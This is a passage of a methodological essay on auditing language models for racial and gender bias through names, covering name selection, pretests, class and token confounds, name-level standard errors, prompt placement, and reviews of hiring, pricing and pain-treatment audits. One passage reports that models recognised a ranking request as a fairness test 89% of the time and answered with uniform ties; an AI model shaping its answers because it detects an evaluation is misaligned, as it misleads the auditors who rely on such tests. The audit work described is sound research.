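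Common names represent far more people, but many of them are weak indicators of race. A model given only the name Ashley has little basis for inferring that the user is Black. If the researcher counts her as Black anyway, the study will underestimate any effect of race on the model's responses, just as wrong labels shrink the measured gap between groups.

Distinctive names are better than common ones for testing whether a model reacts to perceived race at all, because they are the most likely to produce a reaction. Estimating how much names affect Black users as a whole requires common names too, with each name weighted by the number of Black people who have it. Tzioumis points out that a full range of names also lets researchers test whether an outcome changes steadily with the strength of a name's association with race. In an audit, a steady change would be better evidence of a reaction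 to race than a gap between two extremes, although class could produce the same pattern.

For gender, this conflict mostly disappears, because many of the most popular names are strongly gendered. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used the 25 most popular male and female names, reasoning that these would appear often in training data. Jacob and Emily, for example, are common and easy to recognise as male and female. But some popular names are less clearly gendered, such as Taylor and Alexis, which are on the female list. The lists are based on births in the 2000s, so the names would suit an audit of advice to young adults better than an audit of retirement advice.

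### Whether to add a surname

Surnames help most with Hispanic and Asian identities. In the mortgage data, half of the Hispanic applicants had a first name that was at least 65% Hispanic, while most had a surname that was more than 80% Hispanic. Black surnames are much less distinctive. Gaddis counted only nine majority-Black surnames among the 1,000 most common in the United States, and another 15 that were 40% to 50% Black. Crabtree and colleagues therefore had to set their threshold at 45% for Black surnames, compared with 90% for white and Asian surnames and 80% for Hispanic ones.

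Earlier hiring audits often gave applicants with Black first names a mix of surnames, some held mostly by Black people and others mostly by white people, which may have made the applicants' race less clear. More recent audits tend to match first names and surnames by race. Crabtree and colleagues deliberately combined English first names with Asian surnames, and respondents thought people with these names were more likely to be US citizens than people with Asian first names and surnames. Adding a surname can therefore change other impressions as well as perceived race.

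In a first-person audit, the choice also depends on what information the chatbot would normally have about the user. A résumé gives a full name, but a user may have told the chatbot only a first name. Tonneau and colleagues used first names alone, in a line written to look like an entry in the chatbot's memory. This is realistic, but it omits surnames, which carry much of the signal for Hispanic and Asian users. Researchers who use surnames can pair each first name with several, so that the effect of one surname isn't mistaken for the effect of the first name.

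### Pretesting on people and on the model

Gaddis tested 200 first names on 7,881 people, some of whom also saw surnames. Names commonly chosen by highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, were less likely to be perceived as Black than names commonly chosen by less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. A researcher could not have found this difference in perception from birth records alone.

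A pretest on people can be small. For *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas*, the researchers asked 100 Americans to guess the race and gender of 31 names. They used 24 of the names, four for each combination of race and gender, all of which at least 80% of raters had guessed correctly. They preregistered this pretest along with the main experiment. With 100 raters, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject poor names but not to rank the good ones.

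An audit of a language model needs a second pretest, on the model itself. In the simplest version, the researcher puts each name into the same prompts as the main audit, asks the model many times to infer the user's race or gender, and records how often each name gets the intended answer. These questions belong in separate conversations because asking them in the main audit would draw the model's attention to the attribute being tested.

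Tonneau and colleagues ran such a test for race and found that models seldom inferred that a user with a Black name was Black. The models could answer Black, White or Unknown. Depending on the list of names, GPT-5.2 answered Black for 9% to 36% of the prompts with Black names, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 5% to 11%. OLMo 2 7B, another small model, answered White almost every time. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from surveys, because survey respondents saw little besides the name and had no option to say that they didn't know.

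Bayes' rule suggests one reason for the low rates. When the prompt had no name, the two smaller models nearly always gave the user's race as White. If a model starts with a 98% probability that the user is white and a 2% probability that the user is Black, a name 20 times as common among Black people as among white people raises the probability of a Black user to only 29%, so White is still the better guess. GPT-5.2 answered Unknown when it had no cue, so its low rates may be due more to caution.

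A model may react even to names it won't label, so it is better to fix the list before the main audit and report each name's recognition rate than to drop the names the model fails to recognise. The researcher can then check whether the effect is larger for names the model recognises. Tonneau and colleagues found some evidence that it is. Where the race a model inferred had a significant effect on its answers, that effect was consistently larger than the effect of the race the researchers meant to signal.

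The result of a pretest on one model may not hold for another. Gerszberg and colleagues checked their gendered names with a Google embedding model, which represents each name as a point in space, and found that male and female names formed separate clusters. This confirms that the names carry gender information, but most of the models they audited came from other companies.

### Gender-neutral names and pronouns

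Validated names are hardest to find for non-binary users. Social Security data divide births into male and female, and neither the mortgage data nor the voter dataset includes gender. Researchers usually use gender-neutral names instead, although these are a poor proxy for non-binary identity.

Gender-neutral names are also hard to define. Gerszberg and colleagues started with American baby names since 1910, removed every name whose female and male percentages differed by more than 50 points, and kept the 25 most common of the rest. Under this rule, a name that is 75% female still counts as neutral. Because the data pool more than a century of births, a name that changed from mostly male to mostly female can also look neutral overall. Leslie, which is on the list, has changed in roughly this way. A researcher could avoid both problems by using only the birth years that match the imagined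 user and requiring a more even split, such as 40% to 60% female.

Another approach is to state the pronouns. Gerszberg and colleagues made three versions of each neutral name, so that one résumé belonged to Jordan (she/her), another to Jordan (he/him) and a third to Jordan (they/them). Because the name stays the same, its length, rarity and class associations can't explain a difference between the versions. The design also includes non-binary users who use they/them.

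The results for they/them were inconsistent. Among the older models in the audit, Llama 2 7B and Mistral recommended higher pay for men than for non-binary applicants, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B did the opposite. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully understood the pronouns. In their experiment with human employers, Kline and colleagues found no significant effect of listing gender-neutral pronouns, but this estimate was less precise than those for race and gender.

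Stating pronouns also brings back the problem that models are cautious when identity is stated openly. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave models moral dilemmas about people whose gender and race were either stated outright or had to be worked out from a logic puzzle. When the labels were hidden, models made decisions that harmed the person more often, by 4.4 percentage points on average, and the shift remained when the researchers counted only puzzles that the models had solved correctly. On average, the models slightly favoured non-binary people when the labels were stated and slightly disfavoured them with the hardest puzzles. A few models moved the other way. A logic puzzle is very different from an ordinary conversation, but the result suggests that an audit using stated pronouns could underestimate bias.

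Listing pronouns after a name may also suggest age or political views, because not everyone does it. Comparing "Jordan (they/them)" with plain "Jordan" would mix the effect of listing any pronouns with the effect of these particular ones. Comparing it with "Jordan (she/her)" and "Jordan (he/him)" better isolates the effect of the particular pronouns, and adding plain "Jordan" as a fourth version would show how much listing any pronouns changes the model's responses.

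## Separating the effect of the group from that of the particular names

When a researcher changes a user's name from Emily to Lakisha, the model may infer a different race, but it may also infer a different income, age, religion or birthplace, and it has to process a rarer word. If the answers then differ, race is only one possible reason. The difference may also be specific to the few names tested. Testing more names helps with this last problem, but it doesn't remove associations that most of the names share. If the model associates most distinctively Black names with a low income, using fifty of them instead of five won't separate the effect of race from that of income.

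### What else changes with the name

The best-documented confound (something that varies with the attribute under study) is social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on their résumés, but later surveys give reason to doubt this. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 11,530 people about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents guessed that people with white and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by those with Black names and then those with Hispanic names.

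An employer might not act on such guesses. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, combined a survey of name perceptions with a correspondence audit that measured how US state legislators behaved. Legislators' reply rates were related to whether a name suggested low socioeconomic status, even among names from the same racial group.

Two names can be equally distinctive of race and still differ in class. In the New York birth records that Gaddis used, about 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did the same share of those named Jabari. But only 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57% of the Jabaris' mothers. Class had a large effect on whether respondents recognised a name as Black. They did so 92% of the time for names from the quarter with the least educated mothers and 60% of the time for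 names from the quarter with the most educated. For white names, the effect was smaller and in the opposite direction, with recognition rates of 64% for the least educated quarter and 76% for the most educated.

Language models also associate race with class. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered "lower-class" 12% of the time when asked for the socioeconomic status of a Black person and 4% of the time for a white person. It gave more upper-class answers for Asian names than for other names. But such associations don't necessarily affect a model's decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* gives the example of a model that links a surname to an elite university. That link alone doesn't show that the surname changes the model's decisions.

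Names can suggest age because they go in and out of fashion. If the women's names on a list were popular in the 1980s and the men's names in the 2010s, an audit of gender also compares different ages. Names can suggest religion and migration history too. For example, Orthodox Jewish and West African names appear on lists of distinctively white and Black names. Landgrave and Weller found that names affected people's perceptions of both migrant status and class.

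Some names also belong to famous people. An and Rudinger (2023) point out in *Nichelle and Nancy* that a model should give different birth years for Adam Smith, the economist, and Bessie Smith, the singer. Pairing first names and surnames at random can accidentally produce a famous person's name, so it helps to search for the full names before using them.

### Frequency and tokens

The remaining confounds are how often a name appears in training text and how it is split into tokens. In 2021, Wolfe and Caliskan found that white men's names appeared most often in the text used to train language models. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, so these names were also more likely to be a single token. A model might therefore treat Nichelle and Nancy differently because of their frequency or tokenization, even if it had the same associations with Black and white women.

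An and Rudinger tested this with multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's name. They inserted 686 first names and recorded, for each name, how often the model chose wrong options containing particular words. With Nichelle, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong options containing the word "violent". These results gave each name a profile of errors. They then checked whether a simple rule could sort two sets of names by their profiles. An accuracy of about 50% would mean that the model treated the two sets alike.

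For BERT, a Google model from 2018, accuracy was close to 100% in most comparisons. The rule could separate Black women's names from white women's names when all of them were single tokens, and names with fewer tokens from names with more within one demographic group, so race and token length each mattered with the other held fixed. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2, and all three models are far smaller and older than current chatbots. Token length also varies by model. "Nancy" is one token for BERT but two for GPT-2, so a researcher has to count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under audit.

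A more recent study, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), compared several of these attributes at once. It gave small, locally run models 30 sentences with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which of two names fitted better. Half the trials paired names of the same gender, one popular in the 1980s and the other in the 2010s, while the rest paired names of different genders from the same decade. The abstract mentions six models, but the 300,000 answers come from five, with 60,000 from each. The paper is also inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma it tested.

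The order in which the names were shown had the largest effect. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Among the attributes of the names, Bhetwal and colleagues rank gender first, followed by age, popularity and race. All five models favoured female names and popular names, though Llama favoured popular names only barely, and four favoured older names. Three models favoured whiter names and two very slightly favoured less white ones, so the general preference for white names reported in the abstract did not hold for every model.

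The pairs isolate only age and gender. For popularity and race, Bhetwal and colleagues used a regression, which is weaker evidence because names that differed in these attributes also differed in other ways. The preference for older names is partly sensible, since someone turning 45 is more likely to have a name from the 1980s than one from the 2010s.

Bhetwal and colleagues found that the names the models preferred were no longer or shorter in tokens than average, and left token length out of the regression. This doesn't overturn An and Rudinger's result, because the names came from lists of the 500 most popular in each decade, which contain few of the rare names that tokenizers break into many pieces. An average over all names can also hide an effect that appears when race is held fixed. Token length may matter less in newer models, but checking it takes little work.

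### Information equivalence

Survey researchers have a term for the condition that a clean name swap would have to meet. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about its background features. Only the belief under study should change. Let B(name) be everything that a model infers about the user from a name, apart from race. The condition is then

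B(Lakisha) = B(Emily).

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that a study isolates the effect of the group. It keeps the rest of the prompt the same for both names, but readers fill in what the prompt leaves out, and may do so differently for Lakisha and Emily. Dafoe and colleagues showed this kind of inference in an experiment where 3,080 Americans read about an unnamed country developing nuclear weapons. Those who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States.

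These respondents were reasoning sensibly. Democracies do tend to have those features, so learning that a country is a democracy is evidence that it has them. In the same way, anyone who knows that Black Americans have lower incomes on average will guess a lower income for Lakisha. A name could signal race alone only if the reader believed race was unrelated to everything else.

Researchers can detect the problem with a placebo test, which measures a belief that the manipulation should not affect. Dafoe and colleagues ran one on an experiment about welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. One version of the scenario also described the applicant's quality as a worker as "Poor" or "Excellent". Adding this detail reduced the differences between names in what respondents assumed about most other traits, including work experience and criminal record. But respondents' assumptions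 about whether the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child still differed by name.

The same test works on a language model if the researcher, when pretesting names for race, also asks the model to guess the user's income, age, religion and country of birth. If the average guesses differ between groups of names, the names convey more than the intended attribute. Similar guesses are less conclusive, because a name can affect a model's answers even when the model declines to label it. The names' token length and frequency need a separate check, since they could change an answer without changing what the model infers about the user.

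### Matching, crossing and controlling

One remedy is to compare names that differ in race but are matched on class, age or token length. With Gaddis's data, a researcher could match on class by comparing Jabari with a white name whose bearers' mothers have similar education. But names like Jabari also signal race less strongly. If the gap in a chatbot's answers shrinks after matching, class may have caused part of the original gap, or the chatbot may no longer be detecting race from the names. Recognition rates from a pretest help to distinguish these explanations.

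A crossed design deliberately varies the confound. To separate race from class, the researcher uses four sets of names, typical of Black or white people whose mothers have more or less education, and compares the races within each class and the classes within each race. If the model reacts only to class, the racial gap should disappear within each class.

Each name also needs to be paired with every request. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) audited five models in hiring, lending and medical triage, and in each field they tested 12 fictitious applications under all 40 names. In a side test of reworded instructions, they used only some of the combinations. Black names appeared to score 0.32 lower, but the subset happened to pair them with weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

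A researcher can also state the background facts, so that the model has less to infer. In one survey, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues told respondents that the named person had a high school diploma, a degree from a public university or a degree from an Ivy League university. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than those with white names, though the gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates. Dafoe and colleagues found that stating facts corrects beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not about others. Each added detail also makes the imagined person less plausible. In a first-person audit, a recipe request that begins with the user's income, age and religion would look very much like a test.

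*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of explanations that models wrote for students in India and the United States, suggests that class might account for much of the difference between groups. When student profiles included income and schooling, income produced 34 significant differences between groups, the most of any attribute. Race, caste and gender made no significant difference in most conditions.

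A researcher can record each name's class and age associations, frequency and token length, then use regression to estimate the difference between groups with these held constant. This works only if the groups overlap on these characteristics. If every Black name on the list is rarer than every white name, there are no Black and white names of similar frequency to compare, and the regression can only extrapolate.

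Controls can also remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure. If race is a bundle of elements, as Sen and Wasow describe it, class may be one of them, and a study that controls for class would then measure only part of the effect of race. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) criticises research that measures the effect of race "in excess of" racial differences in housing, education and health, and argues that the logic fails however careful the experiment.

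Suppose a chatbot recommends salaries $900 lower for Black names than for white names, and the gap falls to $300 when the names are matched on class. The $300 estimates the effect of race beyond class, but users with the original Black names are still told to ask for $900 less. If the model associates the name Lakisha with poverty because it is a Black name, the other $600 also comes from a racial stereotype, and leaving it out would make the chatbot look fairer than it is. An and Rudinger similarly argue that even if token length explained the whole difference, the same groups would still be treated worse, although engineers would have a better idea of how to fix it.

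It therefore makes sense to handle confounds case by case. If the Black names on a list happen to be older than the white ones, the age difference is an accident of the list, and the researcher can correct it without losing anything. Class is harder because names also signal class outside the experiment. Reporting the gap both with and without a control for class lets readers use the figure that fits their question.

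### Names as a sample

Even perfectly matched names are only a few of the names that a group uses, and they differ from one another. Gaddis found that a quarter of the Black first names in the survey were perceived as Black by fewer than 75% of respondents, even with a Black surname attached. Gaddis also describes three hiring audits that addressed similar questions at about the same time but reached quite different findings on racial discrimination. The one that found no discrimination had signalled race with Black surnames and generic or white first names. The names are an obvious possible explanation for the different findings, though other differences between the audits might explain them instead.

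A researcher who wants to generalise beyond the names on the list has to treat them as a sample, as a pollster treats voters. Suppose an audit uses *k* names per group and collects *r* answers for each name. Let σₙ be the standard deviation of the names' true averages within a group, and σₑ the standard deviation of individual answers for the same name. The standard error of the difference between the two groups, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the true difference, is

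√(2(σₙ²/*k* + σₑ²/(*kr*))).

Extra answers per name shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only with more names.

In an audit of salary advice where σₙ is $1,000 and σₑ is $5,000, five names with 1,000 answers each give a standard error of √(2(200,000 + 5,000)), or about $640. Fifty names with 100 answers each require the same number of answers but give a standard error of √(2(20,000 + 5,000)), or about $224. With five names, even an unlimited number of answers would only reduce it to about $632.

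An analyst who ignores the variation between names and treats all 5,000 answers per group as independent drops the first term and gets $100 in both cases. This makes chance differences look significant. The last column of the table shows how often an audit using $100 would report a significant gap at the usual 5% level if the two groups did not differ.

| Names per group | Answers per name | Correct standard error | Ignoring name variation | False alarms |
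|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | $640 | $100 | 76% |
| 50 | 100 | $224 | $100 | 38% |
| 500 | 10 | $118 | $100 | 10% |

If the audit found a gap of $500, the analyst would call it overwhelming evidence because it is five standard errors from zero. Calculated correctly, the gap is 2.2 standard errors from zero with fifty names, which is moderate evidence, and 0.8 with five names, which is hardly any evidence. The standard error of $100 is correct only for a claim about the particular names in the audit.

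The simplest correct analysis is to average the answers for each name and compare the two lists of averages. An audit with five names per group then has ten data points instead of 10,000. A mixed-effects regression with a random intercept for each name, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, does much the same and can also account for differences between requests. The regression assumes that the names are a random sample of those the group uses, which is seldom true of a list of the most distinctive names.

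Researchers who compare models across languages face the same problem. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) reports that standard errors on a measure of accuracy were mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 points when the languages were treated as fixed. When the languages were treated as a sample, every standard error was at least 0.5 points, and many were much larger.

Some audits check their lists by removing one name at a time. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentFairBench* with 30 names, five for each combination of race and gender, and found that no single name accounted for their results. This check guards against distortion by one unusual name, but it doesn't show what results a different list would give. Morla and colleagues concede that their design can't separate a name effect from a group effect.

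*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* offers a stronger check because its three lists of names hardly overlap. For each request, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far adding a name moved the answer from the no-name baseline. The shifts had a correlation of about 0.99 between different lists for the same race, but they also had a correlation of about 0.99 between Black names and white names. Most of the agreement seems to come from how the models react to any name at all, so it doesn't prove that the choice of list hardly matters. To test whether the lists lead to the same conclusions about bias, a researcher has to compare the gaps between groups that each list produces.

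### Many comparisons and small effects

An audit that covers several groups, tasks and models makes many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 84%. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × *i*/*m*, where *i* is its position in the list, and counts it and all those before it as significant.

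None of the 36 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one of them, on hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), a difference that would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

Looking only at the highest and lowest of several groups causes a related error. The range of six random numbers is wider, on average, than the difference between two. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* compared the range across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. Morla and colleagues later calculated that the ratio would be about 2.25 without any bias if the scores were normally distributed.

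A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter, because an audit with enough names and answers can detect almost any gap. For example, a $50 gap in salary advice could be statistically significant but make little difference to anyone negotiating a salary of $100,000. It helps to decide before collecting data how large a difference would matter, and then to report the estimate in dollars or percentage points with its confidence interval.

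The same threshold makes it possible to interpret a nonsignificant result. Vohra and Ravikiran took theirs from an earlier study of charitable aid, in which the largest penalty was 0.067 places in a ranking. After adding more hiring data, they could rule out a penalty above 0.052 places in hiring. In lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the earlier study.

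The apparent size of an effect can also depend on which outcome is measured. Morla and colleagues found differences that remained statistically significant after correction in four of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, all of them in hiring. White men's names received the lowest scores in all four, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was under three points on a 100-point scale. Yet in one of the four, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of the applicants with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of these rates is 0.77, below the 0.80 that US regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination. Many of the fictitious applicants were borderline by design, so a slight change in score could probably decide whether they advanced.

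## Placing the name: someone the model judges, or the user

After choosing names, a researcher has to decide where in the prompt to put them. Lakisha could be an applicant whose résumé the model scores, a stranger selling the user a bicycle, or the user. The table shows six common placements, including one in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message.

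| Placement | Sample prompt | What it resembles in real use | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document to be judged | "Rate this application from 1 to 5. Name: Lakisha Washington …" | Software that screens applicants or patients | Whether the name changes a decision about that person |
| Person the user asks about | "I want to buy a bicycle from Lakisha Washington. What should I offer?" | Advice about a seller, colleague or rival | Whether advice about other people depends on their names |
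| Forced choice | "Who should get the interview, Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington? Pick one." | Filling a single place, though rarely from identical applicants | Which name the model prefers when it has to pick, but not how often that would matter |
| Self-introduction | "My name is Lakisha. How do I ask for a raise?" | A user who gives a name in the request | Whether the answer depends on the name the user gives |
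| System-prompt line | "The user's name is Lakisha." | An app that passes on the name from the user's account | Whether a name in the background changes answers to requests that don't mention it |
| Stored memory | "Things you remember about the user: her name is Lakisha." | An assistant that remembers earlier conversations | Whether a remembered name changes answers to later, unrelated requests |

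The first three rows of the table are third-person audits and the last three are first-person, but the grammar of a prompt doesn't always show which kind an audit is. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Berlincioni, Cultrera and colleagues, 2024) turned statements like "I robbed the woman" into "Sam says: I robbed the woman" and asked models for a yes-or-no ethical judgment. Sam speaks in the first person, but this is a third-person audit because the model is judging Sam on someone else's behalf.

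Most of the evidence comes from third-person audits. First-person designs are newer. They include replaying real ChatGPT requests under different user names and putting a name in the system prompt to test for cultural presumption.

### Two early audits

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko studied advice about a named person in *What's in a Name?*. Their prompts asked how much to offer for a bicycle, car or house, who would win a chess match or an election, how early a team would draft an athlete, and what salary to offer a new employee. Every answer was a number, so nobody had to judge its tone. They wrote 14 questions at three levels of detail each, for a total of 42 templates, and combined these with 40 names. They collected 100 answers for each combination, or 168,000 in all, from a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

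When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle or car, GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers to sellers with Black names than to sellers with white names, and lower offers to women than to men. Outside the sports questions, which the researchers had partly designed to favour Black athletes, Black women's names did worst overall. In the basketball question, the model favoured Black players.

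More detail did not always help. Giving the make and year of a car narrowed the gaps, but describing a house created a racial gap. Some answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding a relevant number nearly always worked. When the prompt gave the bicycle's book value as $500, the suggested offers were virtually identical for all groups.

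In these purchases, a low offer saves the user money at the seller's expense. The audit therefore shows how GPT-4's advice could harm people its users deal with. It does not show what GPT-4 would tell a user called Jamal who wanted to buy a bicycle.

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an e-mail telling a named applicant the outcome of an application. The prompt didn't specify the outcome, so the model had to choose. They combined 41 job settings, four levels of qualification and five wordings to make 820 templates, which they filled with 300 first names. A classifier that could not see the names then sorted more than two million e-mails into acceptances and rejections.

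The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points across models. In the seven job settings that all five models covered, Hispanic men's names had the lowest acceptance rate in three models, and Black women's names had the highest in three. These results are more mixed than An and colleagues' conclusion that the models tended to favour White applicants.

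The gaps also depended on the applicant's stated qualifications. When the prompt called applicants "somewhat qualified", Mistral 7B, a small open model, accepted 53% of White men and 43% of White women. When the prompt called them "highly qualified", the model accepted 98% of both groups. The name mattered most when the rest of the prompt left the answer open, as with the price of a bicycle.

### Newer hiring audits point in different directions

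Both of those audits used models that are now old, and the direction of bias in hiring seems to have changed since. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

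GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

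Gao and colleagues suggest that after 2023 companies changed how they train models to behave, first overcorrecting and then moving towards neutrality. This is plausible, but it relies on a single older model. The release date also can't be the whole explanation, because Salinas and colleagues found much the same disadvantage for Black and female names in GPT-4o, released in 2024, as in GPT-4. They asked for prices, salaries and probabilities rather than a yes or no, which may be why the results differ.

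Gerszberg and colleagues, who compared gendered names with neutral names followed by pronouns, show that the direction of bias can depend on the question asked, even within one audit. They gave each of their models, which are now old, 120 real résumés and asked separately whether to hire the person, how qualified they were and what to pay them. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they usually rated women as better qualified. But most models recommended lower pay for women, with an overall gap of less than three cents on the dollar.

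Gerszberg and colleagues found that pay gaps in Llama 2 7B and Mistral were about twice as large with stated pronouns as with gendered names. This is some evidence that models don't always become more careful when a prompt mentions gender openly, although the two versions of the prompt also used different names.

Results from other audits also conflict. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese applications, reports higher scores for women's names in all five models, with a significant difference in four. In the ranking test of *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o mini ranked women above men, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the opposite. Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no significant differences after correction, used newer models than most of these studies. Recent models that react to names in hiring seem to favour women and Black applicants more often than not, but researchers can't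 assume this of an untested model.

Small biases could also add up if many employers use similar models. Bone and colleagues asked ten open-weight models, which are released for anyone to run, to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%.

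Bone and colleagues attribute most of this rise to better agreement about skills and education, which is partly good for employers. The models tended to prefer Black, female and younger applicants. Age had the largest effect on exclusion, with a post-training exclusion rate of 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The audit signalled age through graduation dates, so the largest inequality it found did not come from the names.

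### What a forced choice measures

Forcing a model to choose between two applicants can reveal a preference too weak to change a rating, but it can also suggest a preference that doesn't exist, because a model with no preference must still pick someone. If it usually picks whoever comes first, as the models in Bhetwal and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank study did, the order of the names may decide the outcome. Bone and colleagues dealt with this by putting each applicant first in half of the trials.

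Reversing the order doesn't solve every problem with paired comparisons. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, compared résumés that signalled ethnic background through activities and interests instead of names. When they forbade ties, one group's implied selection rate was only 0.39 times the rate for Anglo applicants, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, the disparity disappeared, and seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie.

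Ties are hard to interpret too. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under names that suggested four different races. The models ranked all four equally every time. But they always did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models handled race with special care. The models may have tied the applications just because the text was nearly identical. They probably also recognised the request as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

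To address this, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison by putting the names on applications of varying quality. They balanced the sets so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each list position. Only 2% of the models' descriptions now mentioned a bias test. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the estimates are too imprecise to establish which effect is larger.

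### Names and stated race in pain treatment

Earlier audits of how models assess pain stated the patient's race outright, so the models' caution about such labels could have hidden a bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested the same case with the patient described as "a 38-year-old Black woman" and with only a name and an age at the start, in the form "Patient: Lakisha Washington, age 38."

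Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some of which were the same model with step-by-step reasoning turned on or off. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment, including whether to give an opioid. All 24 configurations answered six cases that the researchers had prepared for the study, and 17 of them also answered 50 cases written by a clinician. For each case, Young and Matthews compared the models' answers for seven other identities with their answers for a White man.

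None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. There is strong evidence that pain ratings differed little or not at all. On the clinician's cases, the data ruled out an average gap of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The evidence on opioid decisions is less certain. A smaller first study with four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

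Using names also did not uncover any bias that labels had missed. Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration. All six came from prompts that stated race, and in each the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often. For example, with reasoning off, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's when the prompt stated their race. With names, the difference was 0.14 points and was not significant after correction.

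Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when given the same prompt again. Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than repeating the prompt did, but by a median of only half a percentage point. The choice of model mattered far more. The White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration.

Gemma 3 12B rated nearly every group's pain slightly higher than that of White men, but almost all of the difference came from comparisons with one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker, rather than the other, Todd Walsh. Researchers who used only Greg Baker as the reference name could have mistaken this quirk for an effect of race.

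The other finding came from a pilot in which the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, and the other two did so in most answers, so the name could hardly affect the results. Including the bicycle's book value had the same effect in Salinas and colleagues' audit, which means a model can look unbiased because the prompt already contains the answer.

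### Why results about applicants don't carry over to users

The newer audits do not show that a chatbot which treats Lakisha's job application fairly will also treat her fairly as a user. Abeliuk and colleagues warn against this inference on the basis of definitions, but the differences between the two tasks are also good practical reasons to avoid it.

An audit that measures only yes-or-no decisions can't capture the tone or detail of advice. As Abeliuk and colleagues recognise, neither third-person nor first-person audits are limited to such decisions by definition. A third-person audit can examine reference letters, and a first-person one can examine which products a system recommends to a user. But the large hiring audits mostly measure decisions, so they offer little evidence about the quality of advice.

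In a screening prompt, the model judges the person named on the application. When a user asks for a soup recipe, the user's name is irrelevant to the task and the model may ignore it, so effects on users could be smaller than effects on applicants. They could also be larger if the model responds less carefully because a recipe request looks less like a bias test.

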